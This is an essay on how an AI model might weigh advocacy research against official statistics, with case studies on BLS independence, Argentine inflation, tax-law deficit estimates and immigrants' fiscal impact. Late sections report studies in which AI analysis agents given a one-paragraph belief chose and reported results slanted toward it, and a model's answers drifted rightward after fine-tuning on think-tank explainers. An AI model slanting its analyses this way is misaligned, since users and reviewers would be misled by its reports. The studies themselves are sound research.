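Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), so an advocacy organization's economist nearly took charge of the official figures. Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, on August 7, 2026.

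Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation in the year between McEntarfer's firing and the confirmation vote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. Hours before the vote, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to her firing. An agency controlled by the president would have had little reason to publish figures that went against the government's interest.

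There is much more evidence that the data have become less precise and less complete. More than a third of senior BLS positions were vacant at the start of 2026, according to estimates. The agency has cut the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. Because of a 43-day government shutdown, there is no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the agency's history, and no monthly inflation rate for October or November. In the terms used earlier, the cuts have probably increased $\varepsilon$, but nobody has shown that they changed $b$.

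Most of the 13 federal statistical agencies also lost 20 to 30 percent of their staff after fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025), and the Education Department's statistics center dismissed all but three employees. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the agencies still had substantially fewer staff, less purchasing power and significant gaps in leadership. The association is an interested party, since it lobbies for these agencies.

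Bloom and colleagues estimate that trust in official statistics is worth about $25 to the economy for every dollar of the BLS budget. They measured how much economic policy uncertainty rose after the firing of the BLS commissioner, then calculated what a rise of that size usually costs the economy. They admit the estimate is rough, and the firing's effect is hard to separate from that of a bad jobs report released the same day. One of the four researchers, Groshen, is herself a former BLS commissioner, but two others work at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. The labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* also warns that funding cuts are undermining the agency's data, so support for BLS doesn't follow party lines.

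### When the official number is false

Official statistics can become very unreliable, as Argentina's inflation figures did. In early 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, collected prices from a large supermarket's website between October 2007 and March 2011 and found an inflation rate nearly three times the official one. The same method produced rates close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so the use of online prices is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

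Argentina's government fined private economists who published higher inflation estimates than its own. Opposition members of Congress then began publishing the average of those estimates. For 2012 they reported inflation of 25.6 percent, while the government reported 10.8 percent. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013 and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government rebuilt the price index.

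An assistant that always preferred official estimates would have given users the official figure of 10.8 percent, and one that discounted partisan sources would have given too little weight to the opposition's figure, which was much closer to the truth. Either assistant should have changed its answer based on price data that neither the government nor the opposition controlled.

Advocacy research is most useful as a check on government when it brings in data of this kind, or when the official count is incomplete, as the CDC's abortion count is. It can also help when a government stops measuring something. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* argues that the Trump administration is damaging the government's ability to measure the effects of its cuts to food assistance and Medicaid. The Center is a left-leaning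 think tank that opposes those cuts, so its own estimates of the harm would need checking, but there may soon be no official figures for some effects. An advocacy organization that only reanalyzes official data using assumptions that favor its position is a weaker check, although it may expose an official assumption worth debating.

### When the government is a party to the dispute

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) estimated that Trump's 2025 tax law would add $1.8 trillion to deficits through 2034, after accounting for its effects on economic growth. The Congressional Budget Office's comparable figure is $4.2 trillion, and other estimates range from $3.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion. These numbers come from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. The Committee campaigns for smaller deficits, so it has a reason to draw attention to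 the gap, but anyone can look up the figures.

Economists at the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) work for the president, and an assistant should treat their estimate of the president's main law as it would an advocacy organization's. A model with a built-in preference for government sources could easily miss that the CEA is neither a statistical agency nor a nonpartisan body. The problem isn't limited to one party. In the newsletter article *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, libertylensecon describes optimism as common at the CEA and cites a growth forecast by President Biden's council as an example.

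It helps to find out where the estimates differ. Before counting any effect on growth, the CEA and CBO put the law's cost at $4.0 trillion and $4.1 trillion. The CEA then subtracts $2.2 trillion for faster growth, while CBO adds $0.1 trillion. Almost the whole dispute is therefore about growth, where the CEA is the outlier. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025) also found the administration's growth forecast well above both CBO's and the median private forecaster's in later years. An assistant could lead with CBO's $4.2 trillion, attribute the $1.8 trillion estimate to the White House, and explain that the lower figure depends on much faster growth than most forecasters expect.

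Statistical agencies need to be treated differently, because the government can have a stake in their figures without having written them. The most suspicious case would be a change of method that wasn't announced in advance and made the president look better.

### Judging independence agency by agency

Defenders of official estimates can accept all this and reply that models should assess each agency separately rather than treat "the government" as one source. CBO answers to Congress, the CEA works for the president, and BLS has a career staff with a single political appointee. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in data or methods, and that BLS will announce it in advance along with the supporting research. Outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) already includes separate profiles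 of the agencies.

Such judgments need updating. The administration is removing job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and Groshen told Mutikani she fears that statistical staff will be among them. In *Russell Vought’s Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years*, an opinion piece in the liberal New Republic, Noah (2026) warns that an ally of the White House budget director could soon run the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A nomination is a reason to check the agency's future reports more closely, but not to discount those it has already published.

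The reply is good, but it removes part of the policy's appeal, because an assistant that has to assess each agency's independence is again discounting sources by their records, even if those records are much better than most think tanks'. The assistant also has to assess individual statistics, not just agencies. At present it could reasonably lead with the BLS count of jobs while warning that the latest months may be revised, allow for a little more error in the consumer price index than it would have in 2024, and explain that there is no October 2025 unemployment rate if someone asks for it.

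## The case for checking the figure itself

Discounting, balancing and preferring official estimates all involve judging a figure partly by who produced it. Supporters of checking think the producer's name is only a substitute for evidence that an assistant can often inspect directly. An organization's record shows how far off its figures usually are, but a check may show whether this particular figure is wrong, and why.

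A full check has six steps:

1. Find the original report, because a press release or news story may have changed the number or its label.
2. Identify what the report measured, including which people, over what period, and compared with what.
3. List the assumptions that drive the result.
4. Look for the data, and see whether they contain what the estimate needs.
5. Recompute the figure, or change one assumption and see how far the result moves.
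6. Search for published criticism, including from rivals, and for any reply.

### A $14.5 trillion surplus and a $1.15 trillion cost

Suppose a user asks whether immigrants to the United States pay more in taxes than they cost the government. In February 2026 the Cato Institute, which favors more immigration, estimated that immigrants had saved federal, state and local governments $14.5 trillion between 1994 and 2023, including $3.9 trillion in interest. *The Lifetime Fiscal Impact of Immigrants* (Di Martino 2024), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, estimated that 8.7 million recent and expected arrivals would cost $1.15 trillion over their lifetimes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy* estimates that the same 8.7 million people reduce federal deficits by $0.9 trillion from 2024 to 2034.

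Just reading the originals reveals some problems. Di Martino calls all 8.7 million people unlawful immigrants, but CBO says some of them had permission to enter or stay. Cato describes its surplus figure as the lowest possible, mainly because the figure leaves out immigrants' effect on economic growth. But Cato also says in its appendix that including governments' capital spending and receipts would lower the figure by about 4 percent.

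The Manhattan Institute's newer report has a similar problem. In the summary of *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration (2025 Update)*, Di Martino (2025) writes that immigrants without college degrees receive more in benefits than they pay in taxes. But according to the body of the report, a 30-year-old arrival with some college but no bachelor's degree contributes more than $500,000 net over 30 years. The claim may be right as an average over all ages and education levels below a bachelor's degree, but EconoFact repeated it in a fact-check without that qualification.

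The reports also measure different things:

| Estimate | People | Period | Governments | US-born children | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato, 2026 | All immigrants | 1994–2023 | All | Left out of the headline | Not charged |
| Di Martino, 2024 | The 8.7 million | Lifetime | Federal | Left out | Charged |
| Di Martino, 2025 | New immigrants, by age and education | 10 and 30 years | Federal | Included | Not charged |
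| CBO, 2024 | The 8.7 million | 2024–2034 | Federal | Included | Not charged |

The $14.5 trillion and $1.15 trillion figures don't contradict each other. A large group of immigrants could have contributed a surplus over the past 30 years while a less educated group arriving later costs money over its lifetime.

### Public goods and the level of government

The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) is a good place to see how much the assumptions matter, because a panel of scholars ran the same data for 2013 through eight scenarios. They counted 55.5 million immigrants and dependent children. The table gives taxes minus spending per person in three of the scenarios, which differ in how they treat *public goods* such as defense, whose cost hardly depends on the number of residents:

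| Share of public goods charged to immigrants | Federal | State and local | Total | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average share | −$2,650 | −$2,372 | −$5,021 | −$279 billion |
| An average share, but no interest on the debt | −$1,349 | −$1,748 | −$3,096 | −$172 billion |
| Nothing | +$963 | −$1,746 | −$782 | −$43 billion |

The people and their taxes are identical in every row. Assigning them none of the cost of public goods removes 84 percent of the shortfall and turns the federal result from a loss into a gain. Other assumptions matter much less. Assuming that immigrants pay 20 percent less in sales taxes because they send money abroad worsens the total by only $362 per person.

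Charging one additional immigrant nothing for defense makes sense, since an aircraft carrier costs the same either way. But the National Academies panel warns that this becomes "less tenable" for large numbers arriving over many years, which is what Cato studied. Cato replies that defense spending per person has fallen over the decades as the population grew, but that could happen even if population growth raised total spending. Cato has a stronger case for not charging immigrants interest on debts from before they arrived, since they can't have caused those debts.

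State and local governments lose money in all three rows, largely because they pay for schools. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of the Surge in Immigration on State and Local Budgets* also found that the recent surge raised their costs by more than their revenues in 2023. PhillyVoice gives CBO's direct net cost as $9.2 billion. On a wider measure that includes indirect effects, spending rose by $28.6 billion and revenue by $18.8 billion, a net cost of $9.8 billion. The House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Responds to CBO Report on Net Cost of Illegal Immigration* (2025) gives the "direct net cost" as $9.8 billion, apparently mislabeling the wider measure. The difference is small, but an assistant that had only the press release couldn't have known that.

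A year earlier, the House Budget Committee (2024) objected that CBO's federal estimate left out "potentially trillions" in state and local expenses over the next decade. The committee was right about the omission, which CBO had itself disclosed. But to reach even $1 trillion, those expenses would have to average $100 billion a year. That is about three and a half times the wider figure for 2023, before subtracting the taxes immigrants pay.

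### Children and the time horizon

Cato built its model from the National Academies' and published an account of why the results differ. For 2013, in 2024 dollars, Cato has the average immigrant contributing $10,349, while the National Academies' baseline has a cost of $6,424. Cato explains the gap of $16,773 as follows:

| What Cato did differently | Share of the gap | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
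| Left out immigrants' US-born dependents | 45% | $7,500 |
| Charged immigrants nothing for public goods | 32% | $5,400 |
| Counted fees, fines and other nontax revenue | 9% | $1,500 |
| Counted more kinds of spending as public goods | 7% | $1,200 |
| Everything else | 7% | $1,200 |

An assistant can verify the 32 percent from the National Academies' table, in which charging nothing for public goods removed 84 percent of the shortfall. Eighty-four percent of $6,424 is about $5,400, which is 32 percent of the gap.

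It can also reverse Cato's two biggest choices one at a time. Counting the dependents lowers the 2013 surplus from $10,349 per person to about $2,800. Charging an average share of public goods instead lowers it to about $4,900. Making both changes produces a deficit of about $2,600. These figures are rough because Cato measured the changes in sequence, and a different order could change the size of each, but they show that there is still a surplus after either change alone and not after both.

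All four of the changes Cato lists raise the result, which could reflect either slant or a baseline that was too pessimistic. The National Academies panel says that charging immigrants an average share of public goods may overstate the cost of an additional immigrant. Cato is also right to criticize the panel for omitting about $400 billion in nontax revenue, but wrong to say that the panel gave no reason. The panel said it assumed that immigrants don't pay the part that comes from government assets.

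Both ways of treating children have a weakness. The National Academies' baseline counts the schooling of immigrants' children as a cost of immigrants but credits the taxes those children later pay to the native-born. Leaving the children out avoids that inconsistency, but it ignores costs and taxes that wouldn't exist if their parents had never come. A third option is to count the whole second generation, children and adults, which lowers Cato's surplus from $14.5 trillion to $7.9 trillion. That figure probably understates the long-run surplus, because two-thirds of the second generation were born after 1993 and relatively few had started working by 2023.

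Changing only the time horizon can reverse a result. In Di Martino's 2025 estimates, an immigrant who arrives at 50 with some college contributes $90,000 net to the federal budget over 10 years but costs $600,000 over 30, because retirement benefits begin. One who arrives at 30 without a high school diploma contributes $35,000 over 30 years, but costs $130,000 if children and grandchildren are included. That estimate mostly covers the descendants' childhoods, so a longer period might improve the result. The National Academies found that, over 75 years, immigrants and their descendants generally benefit the federal budget and cost state and local governments money.

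The time horizon probably also explains much of the disagreement about the 8.7 million, since a lifetime estimate includes retirement and CBO's projection stops in 2034. Differences in what the estimates count explain less. CBO left out spending that Congress sets each year, but estimated that letting the relevant programs grow with the population would cost $0.2 trillion. Including that cost reduces the gain from $0.9 trillion to $0.7 trillion. Breaking down the rest of the disagreement would require Di Martino's year-by-year results.

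Finally, the user might be asking how immigrants compare with similar people born in the country. Between 1994 and 2013, immigrant adults and their dependents cost governments $3,249 more per adult each year than people whose parents were both born in the United States. When the National Academies panel compared adults of the same age, sex, education, race and number of dependents, the difference shrank to $104, which was not statistically significant.

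### What published criticism adds

The procedure's last step may be the most productive here, because the two institutes have been reading each other's work. *Manhattan Institute’s “Lifetime Fiscal Impact of Immigrants” Report Shows Upside to Immigration* (Bier 2024), a Cato working paper, responded to Di Martino's first report within two months. In the 2025 update, Di Martino accepted Cato's criticism that the first report had let tax credits grow too fast, which made low-skilled immigrants look more expensive. The update also corrected how interest on the debt was assigned to immigrants and stopped assigning them a share of defense spending.

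The two institutes now agree that the average immigrant reduces federal deficits, but they still disagree about immigrants with little education and those without legal status. Di Martino estimates that a new legal immigrant contributes $350,000 over 30 years and that a new unlawful one costs $80,000. Cato estimates that unlawful immigrants reduced deficits by at least $1.7 trillion from 1994 to 2023.

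Both institutes have to estimate the figures for unlawful immigrants, because the Census Bureau survey they use doesn't record legal status. Cato assumes that unlawful immigrants receive 5 percent as much as comparable noncitizens from most programs that exclude them. Di Martino estimates the age and education of each legal category, then applies the results for all immigrants with that age and education. This seems to assign unlawful immigrants the same benefits as legal ones with the same schooling, which would overstate their cost, but it also assigns them the same earnings, which would understate it. Checking the figures can't settle this dispute with the available data, but it can show the user that the disagreement comes from assumptions about a group the survey can't identify.

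### Judging the figure with the source hidden

A stricter version of this policy would hide the organization's name and have the assistant judge only the evidence. Researchers already do something similar in experiments that test whether models favor certain sources. The stricter policy is appealing because an assistant that didn't know which report came from Cato and which from the Manhattan Institute couldn't favor either one because of its source.

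A blind check fails, however, when somebody has selected the evidence. The campaign group in the earlier example, which sent readers three genuine unfavorable studies out of 20, would pass because nothing is wrong with any of the three. Knowing what the group wants gives the assistant a reason to look for the other 17.

The same applies to the choice of assumptions. A reader who didn't know who wrote Cato's report would see several defensible changes to an older model. A reader who knows that Cato favors immigration would also look for changes Cato could have made but didn't, and would find the capital spending in the appendix. A reader who knows that Di Martino proposes replacing low-skilled immigration with high-skilled immigration would ask whether a 30-year window suits that proposal, since it ends before many immigrants' children have worked for long. That question is worth asking, even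 though Di Martino reasonably chose the window because Congress uses it.

Hiding organizations' names also makes it harder to spot when one source repeats another's evidence. Brookings calls immigrants "a fiscal boon to the U.S." and relies on Cato's report for its evidence. With the names removed, an assistant could easily count the Brookings claim as a second study.

A sensible compromise is to hide the organization's name while the assistant checks the definitions and arithmetic, then reveal it when the assistant looks for omissions.

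### How accurately assistants represent sources

An assistant can't check a report it misreads, and published tests give some reason for concern. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue, a third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. The broadcasters have an interest in this result, because assistants use their reporting and compete with them for audiences. The study is also more than a year old, and it tested ordinary answers rather than deliberate checks.

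Research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, come closer to doing the checking required. *Cited but Not Verified* tested two models with different limits on tool calls, such as searches. With a limit of two, the cited sources supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the scores fell to 17 percent and 58 percent, even though more than 92 percent of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers, at the consulting firm PwC, think the models were overloaded with information.

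Their method may make the models look worse than they were. It treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so it may have checked some sentences against sources cited only for later ones. It also counts uncertain cases as failures. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should open the two or three reports that matter rather than collect 50 pages about immigration.

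Scores also vary greatly between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The best system on another benchmark, made up of 100 tasks from real Perplexity use, scored only 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy.

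Some of these mistakes should be cheap to catch. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) points to small verification models that match large ones at judging whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a way to find the step where a research system went wrong. It distinguishes text that misstates its input from citations that were lost or changed along the way. An assistant that reported Di Martino's $80,000 as $800,000 would need a different fix from one that attributed the correct number to Cato.

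All of these tests mainly measure accuracy and faithfulness to sources. An assistant could quote Cato's $14.5 trillion correctly without noticing that it leaves out US-born children. None of the tests measures how often an assistant finds the assumption that drives a result, which is the skill that checking depends on most.

### The costs of checking

The immigration example is unusually easy to check because both institutes start from a public survey and describe their assumptions at length, and the National Academies' researchers shared their model with Cato. Many advocacy organizations publish a number with no supporting data. In those cases an assistant can only read the definitions, compare the number with others, and give it less weight to account for what can't be checked.

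Checking also takes time. The Manhattan Institute's website lists an estimated reading time of 98 minutes for Di Martino's 2025 report. An assistant reads much faster, but a user who wants a quick answer may not want to wait or pay for the assistant to rebuild the report's model. It makes sense to save full checks for figures that would change the answer, especially those far from other estimates.

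The most serious drawback is that the check can be wrong, and a user may trust a wrong answer more because the assistant says it checked. If a check depends on five facts from the reports, and the assistant has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right only 33 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy per fact, that rises to 77 percent. In a long report, an assistant could easily attach the right number to the wrong claim. Cato's report, for example, gives $7.9 trillion both as the federal part of its headline surplus and as the total for all governments when it includes the second generation. If an assistant confused the two, a search for "$7.9 trillion" in the report would seem to confirm its mistake.

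An assistant can also check some figures more closely than others. Nearly every estimate in this dispute has an assumption that someone could attack, so an assistant that examined only the figures it found surprising would keep finding faults on one side. It should apply the same checks to both reports and show its arithmetic so that the user can find any mistake.

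## How slanted advocacy research is

Whether an assistant should discount advocacy research, balance it or check it depends partly on how large the slant usually is, whether an organization's politics predict it, and whether left and right are equally prone to it. Much of the best evidence is about academics, because researchers have been able to watch them analyze data but have rarely been able to watch think tanks do the same.

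### One hypothesis, 73 teams

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs such as pensions and health care. Each team could choose its own methods. Everyone who finished would be a coauthor whatever they found, so the teams had little reason to look for striking results.

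Seventy-one teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17 percent were significantly positive. In their written conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times, and said the data couldn't test it 12 times.

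Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 common decisions and team characteristics, but could not account for 95.2 percent of the variation in the estimates. Neither a team's expertise nor its views on immigration significantly predicted what it found. On this reading, most disagreement among careful analysts is random error, the $\varepsilon$ of the earlier formula, rather than slant.

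Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks the result is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell argues that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they had two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, and that most of their estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it. Think tanks are in the same situation when they answer a loosely worded policy question.

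### Did the teams' politics matter?

Working with the economist George Borjas, Breznau later reached a different conclusion about politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau 2026) returns to the same experiment. Before starting, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, so Borjas and Breznau could sort the teams into three groups. A positive estimate means that immigration raises support for social programs.

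| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Difference from moderates, adjusted | Peer rating of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |

The raw gap between the two committed groups is 0.033. It grows to 0.085 after adjustments for team size, experience and, above all, academic discipline. A difference of that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of results to the 63rd.

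Borjas and Breznau trace 68 percent of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices. These include whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by net arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to use the 2016 survey. They argue that the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it held such choices fixed. If politics affects results by leading a team to prefer one measure, comparing only teams that used the same measure hides the effect.

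The peer ratings came from other participants, who read descriptions of the models without seeing the results. They rated both the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams below the moderates, and the pro-immigration teams lowest. The lower ratings could mean worse research, but Borjas and Breznau point out that the reviewers may have preferred conventional methods.

The finding may not be robust. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that they depended on how the study coded disciplines. If a category contains only one team, the adjustment for that category fits the team exactly, and the team drops out of the comparison. This excluded four teams, whose 80 data points contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Restoring them made the effect statistically insignificant. According to a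 blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics ran 84 models and found a significant effect only in the original study's preferred version and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and see nothing to correct. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas add that these critics have rechecked more than ten studies and never found one robust, which they take as a sign of bias in the checking. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, *The new rule in economics* (2026), makes fun of the significance stars. The original study awards them at the 10 percent level and the reply at 20 percent, when the usual threshold is 5. (The main adjusted gap does pass the usual test, with a p-value of 0.008.)

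The experiment is therefore weak evidence that researchers' politics predict their results. The raw averages differ in the direction the teams' views would suggest, but the gap is small and only nine teams were anti-immigration. Whether the larger gap is real depends on which control variables are used, the kind of choice the study was about. The expected direction is also debatable. A commenter on the blog post notes that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programs, so they would welcome a negative estimate.

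### How defensible choices create slant

Someone choosing among Dube's 32 versions of one analysis could easily slant a figure without false data. Suppose a wage law really reduces employment by 1 percent, and reasonable methods give independent estimates that follow a bell curve around that value, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An institute that runs ten analyses and publishes the most negative will, on average, report a fall of 2.5 percent. A rival that publishes the most positive of ten will report an average rise of 0.5 percent. With 100 analyses each, the averages will be a fall of 3.5 percent and a rise of 1.5 percent. Picking an estimate for its direction turns its random error, $\varepsilon$, into slant, $b$.

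Selective reporting needn't be deliberate. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observed it in AI agents, which keep a record of every statistical model they try. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the immigration surveys and told them to analyze the data rigorously. Some agents also received a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief, and others an anti-immigration one, but none were told what to find. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

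In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they explored, and widened again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents' notes show that both had found a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent pattern, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and looked for a correction. Both interpretations were reasonable, but each agent's beliefs affected which results it examined further.

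The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models tended to give negative results when they used the number of immigrants living in a country and positive results when they used arrivals. The pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often. The two groups' reports differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human teams, although the human figure comes from the disputed comparison above. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which only the agents' choices could have produced.

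*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found larger effects with a stronger push. The share of agents that declared a hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among those strongly inclined to confirm it than among those with a negative outlook on it, depending on the data set.

Reviewers mostly didn't notice anything wrong. Miao and colleagues also had agents analyze three other questions, and an AI reviewer passed 86 percent of all the reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of them and passed 31 by majority, although they often disagreed. An assistant that checks whether a think tank's method is sound would probably pass these reports too. It would have to run some of the alternative analyses to find out how unusual the published figure is.

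None of this evidence measures how slanted a real institute's research is. Institute staff have stronger motives than the academics in the experiment, but they also have rivals who read their work. An agent with a one-paragraph belief is a crude model of both the staff and the academics.

### What think tanks cite

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, identified the scientific papers cited in 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideology and in 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as documents from right-leaning ones, and this difference held in all 17 policy areas the researchers examined. In Congress, documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite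 science as those from committees under Republican control.

The two sides also cite different papers. Both sides had cited 20.5 percent of the papers that think tanks cited at least twice, compared with the 50.6 percent expected by chance. In one example, Furnas and colleagues matched a minimum wage document from the left-of-center Urban Institute with one from the Employment Policies Institute, the source of the 5.01 million figure. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but papers on job losses. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

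That example shows that citing science doesn't make a document accurate. Both documents rest on published research, but a reader of either one would miss what the other covers. The study counts whether a document cites a paper, not whether the paper supports the claim or whether ten others contradict it. It would therefore count a campaign group that cited three real but unrepresentative studies as a user of science, but not an institute that correctly calculated a figure from census data and cited no papers.

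Left-leaning think tanks' citations look somewhat better on conventional measures. Of the papers that only they cited, 44 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 38 percent for the right. They also cited fewer papers that hadn't passed peer review, though such papers were rare on both sides (1.7 and 3.4 percent). Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that suit the left. The left would then have more to cite even if both sides were equally careful. The study's funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, two progressive groups, and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for smaller deficits.

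A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked at the papers both sides cite. These made up 6.7 percent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

The left looks worse on another measure, how often think tanks cite their own side. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) counted 51,704 citations from one think tank's documents to another's. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones.

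That difference may reflect the supply of reports more than either side's habits. Suppose each side favors its own reports by the same factor $k$, and there are $p$ left-leaning reports worth citing for every right-leaning one. Then the left's ratio is $pk = 10$ and the right's is $k/p = 2$, which gives $k \approx 4.5$ and $p \approx 2.2$. So the two sides could be equally insular if the left published a little over twice as much citable work. The trend over time is somewhat better evidence of a real difference. Kim and colleagues found that the left's share of citations to its own side has risen steadily while the right's shows no clear trend, and that new organizations entering the database don't explain this. They also found that documents citing science were less confined to one side.

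A text can lean politically without containing errors. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 147 dry policy explainers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute. The paper considers these explainers factually defensible, yet the model's answers moved to the right in every category tested, by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper also built a set from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress, but it covers different topics, so comparing the two sets can't show which side's explainers lean more.

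### What funding does

Donor trackers can show who funds think tanks, but only when the think tanks disclose their donors. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a less interventionist American foreign policy, launched a Think Tank Funding Tracker in January 2025 covering the top 50 foreign policy think tanks. It counted more than $110 million from foreign governments over five years and almost $35 million from large defense contractors. Only nine of the 50 fully disclosed their donors, and 18 disclosed none. Quincy has a stake in this, since many of those think tanks oppose its views. More importantly, the totals can't show whether the money changed any of the figures the think tanks published.

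The best measurements of slant in advocacy research come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If both groups studied equally good products, about one in five of the favorable sponsored results ($1 - 1/1.27$) would be due to sponsorship. That is a real slant, but an assistant that rejected every sponsored study would lose about four sound results for each slanted one it avoided.

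The usual checks for poor methods didn't reveal the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. So in at least some cases, a reader could avoid part of the slant by using the numbers and ignoring the conclusions.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that psychiatric drugs looked substantially more effective when their manufacturers paid for the trials. Because companies might mainly sponsor trials of their better drugs, it compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. In an example from ScienceBlog, Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Differences in how the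 companies ran the trials didn't explain the effect. Publication bias, the tendency for unfavorable results to stay unpublished, was an important part of it, and Oostrom thinks that registering trials in advance may help.

Policy institutes mostly build models rather than run trials, so cost-effectiveness studies are a closer comparison. These project a drug's costs and benefits from assumptions the analyst chooses. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed such studies for cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin good value, even compared with competing statins, and those findings could hardly all be true.

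Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the numbers, though. In animal research on the same drugs, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found lower efficacy estimates in the industry studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry studies drew favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, so the wording was again more favorable to the drug than the data were. A high rate of favorable results is also partly normal among highly cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor, as did 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

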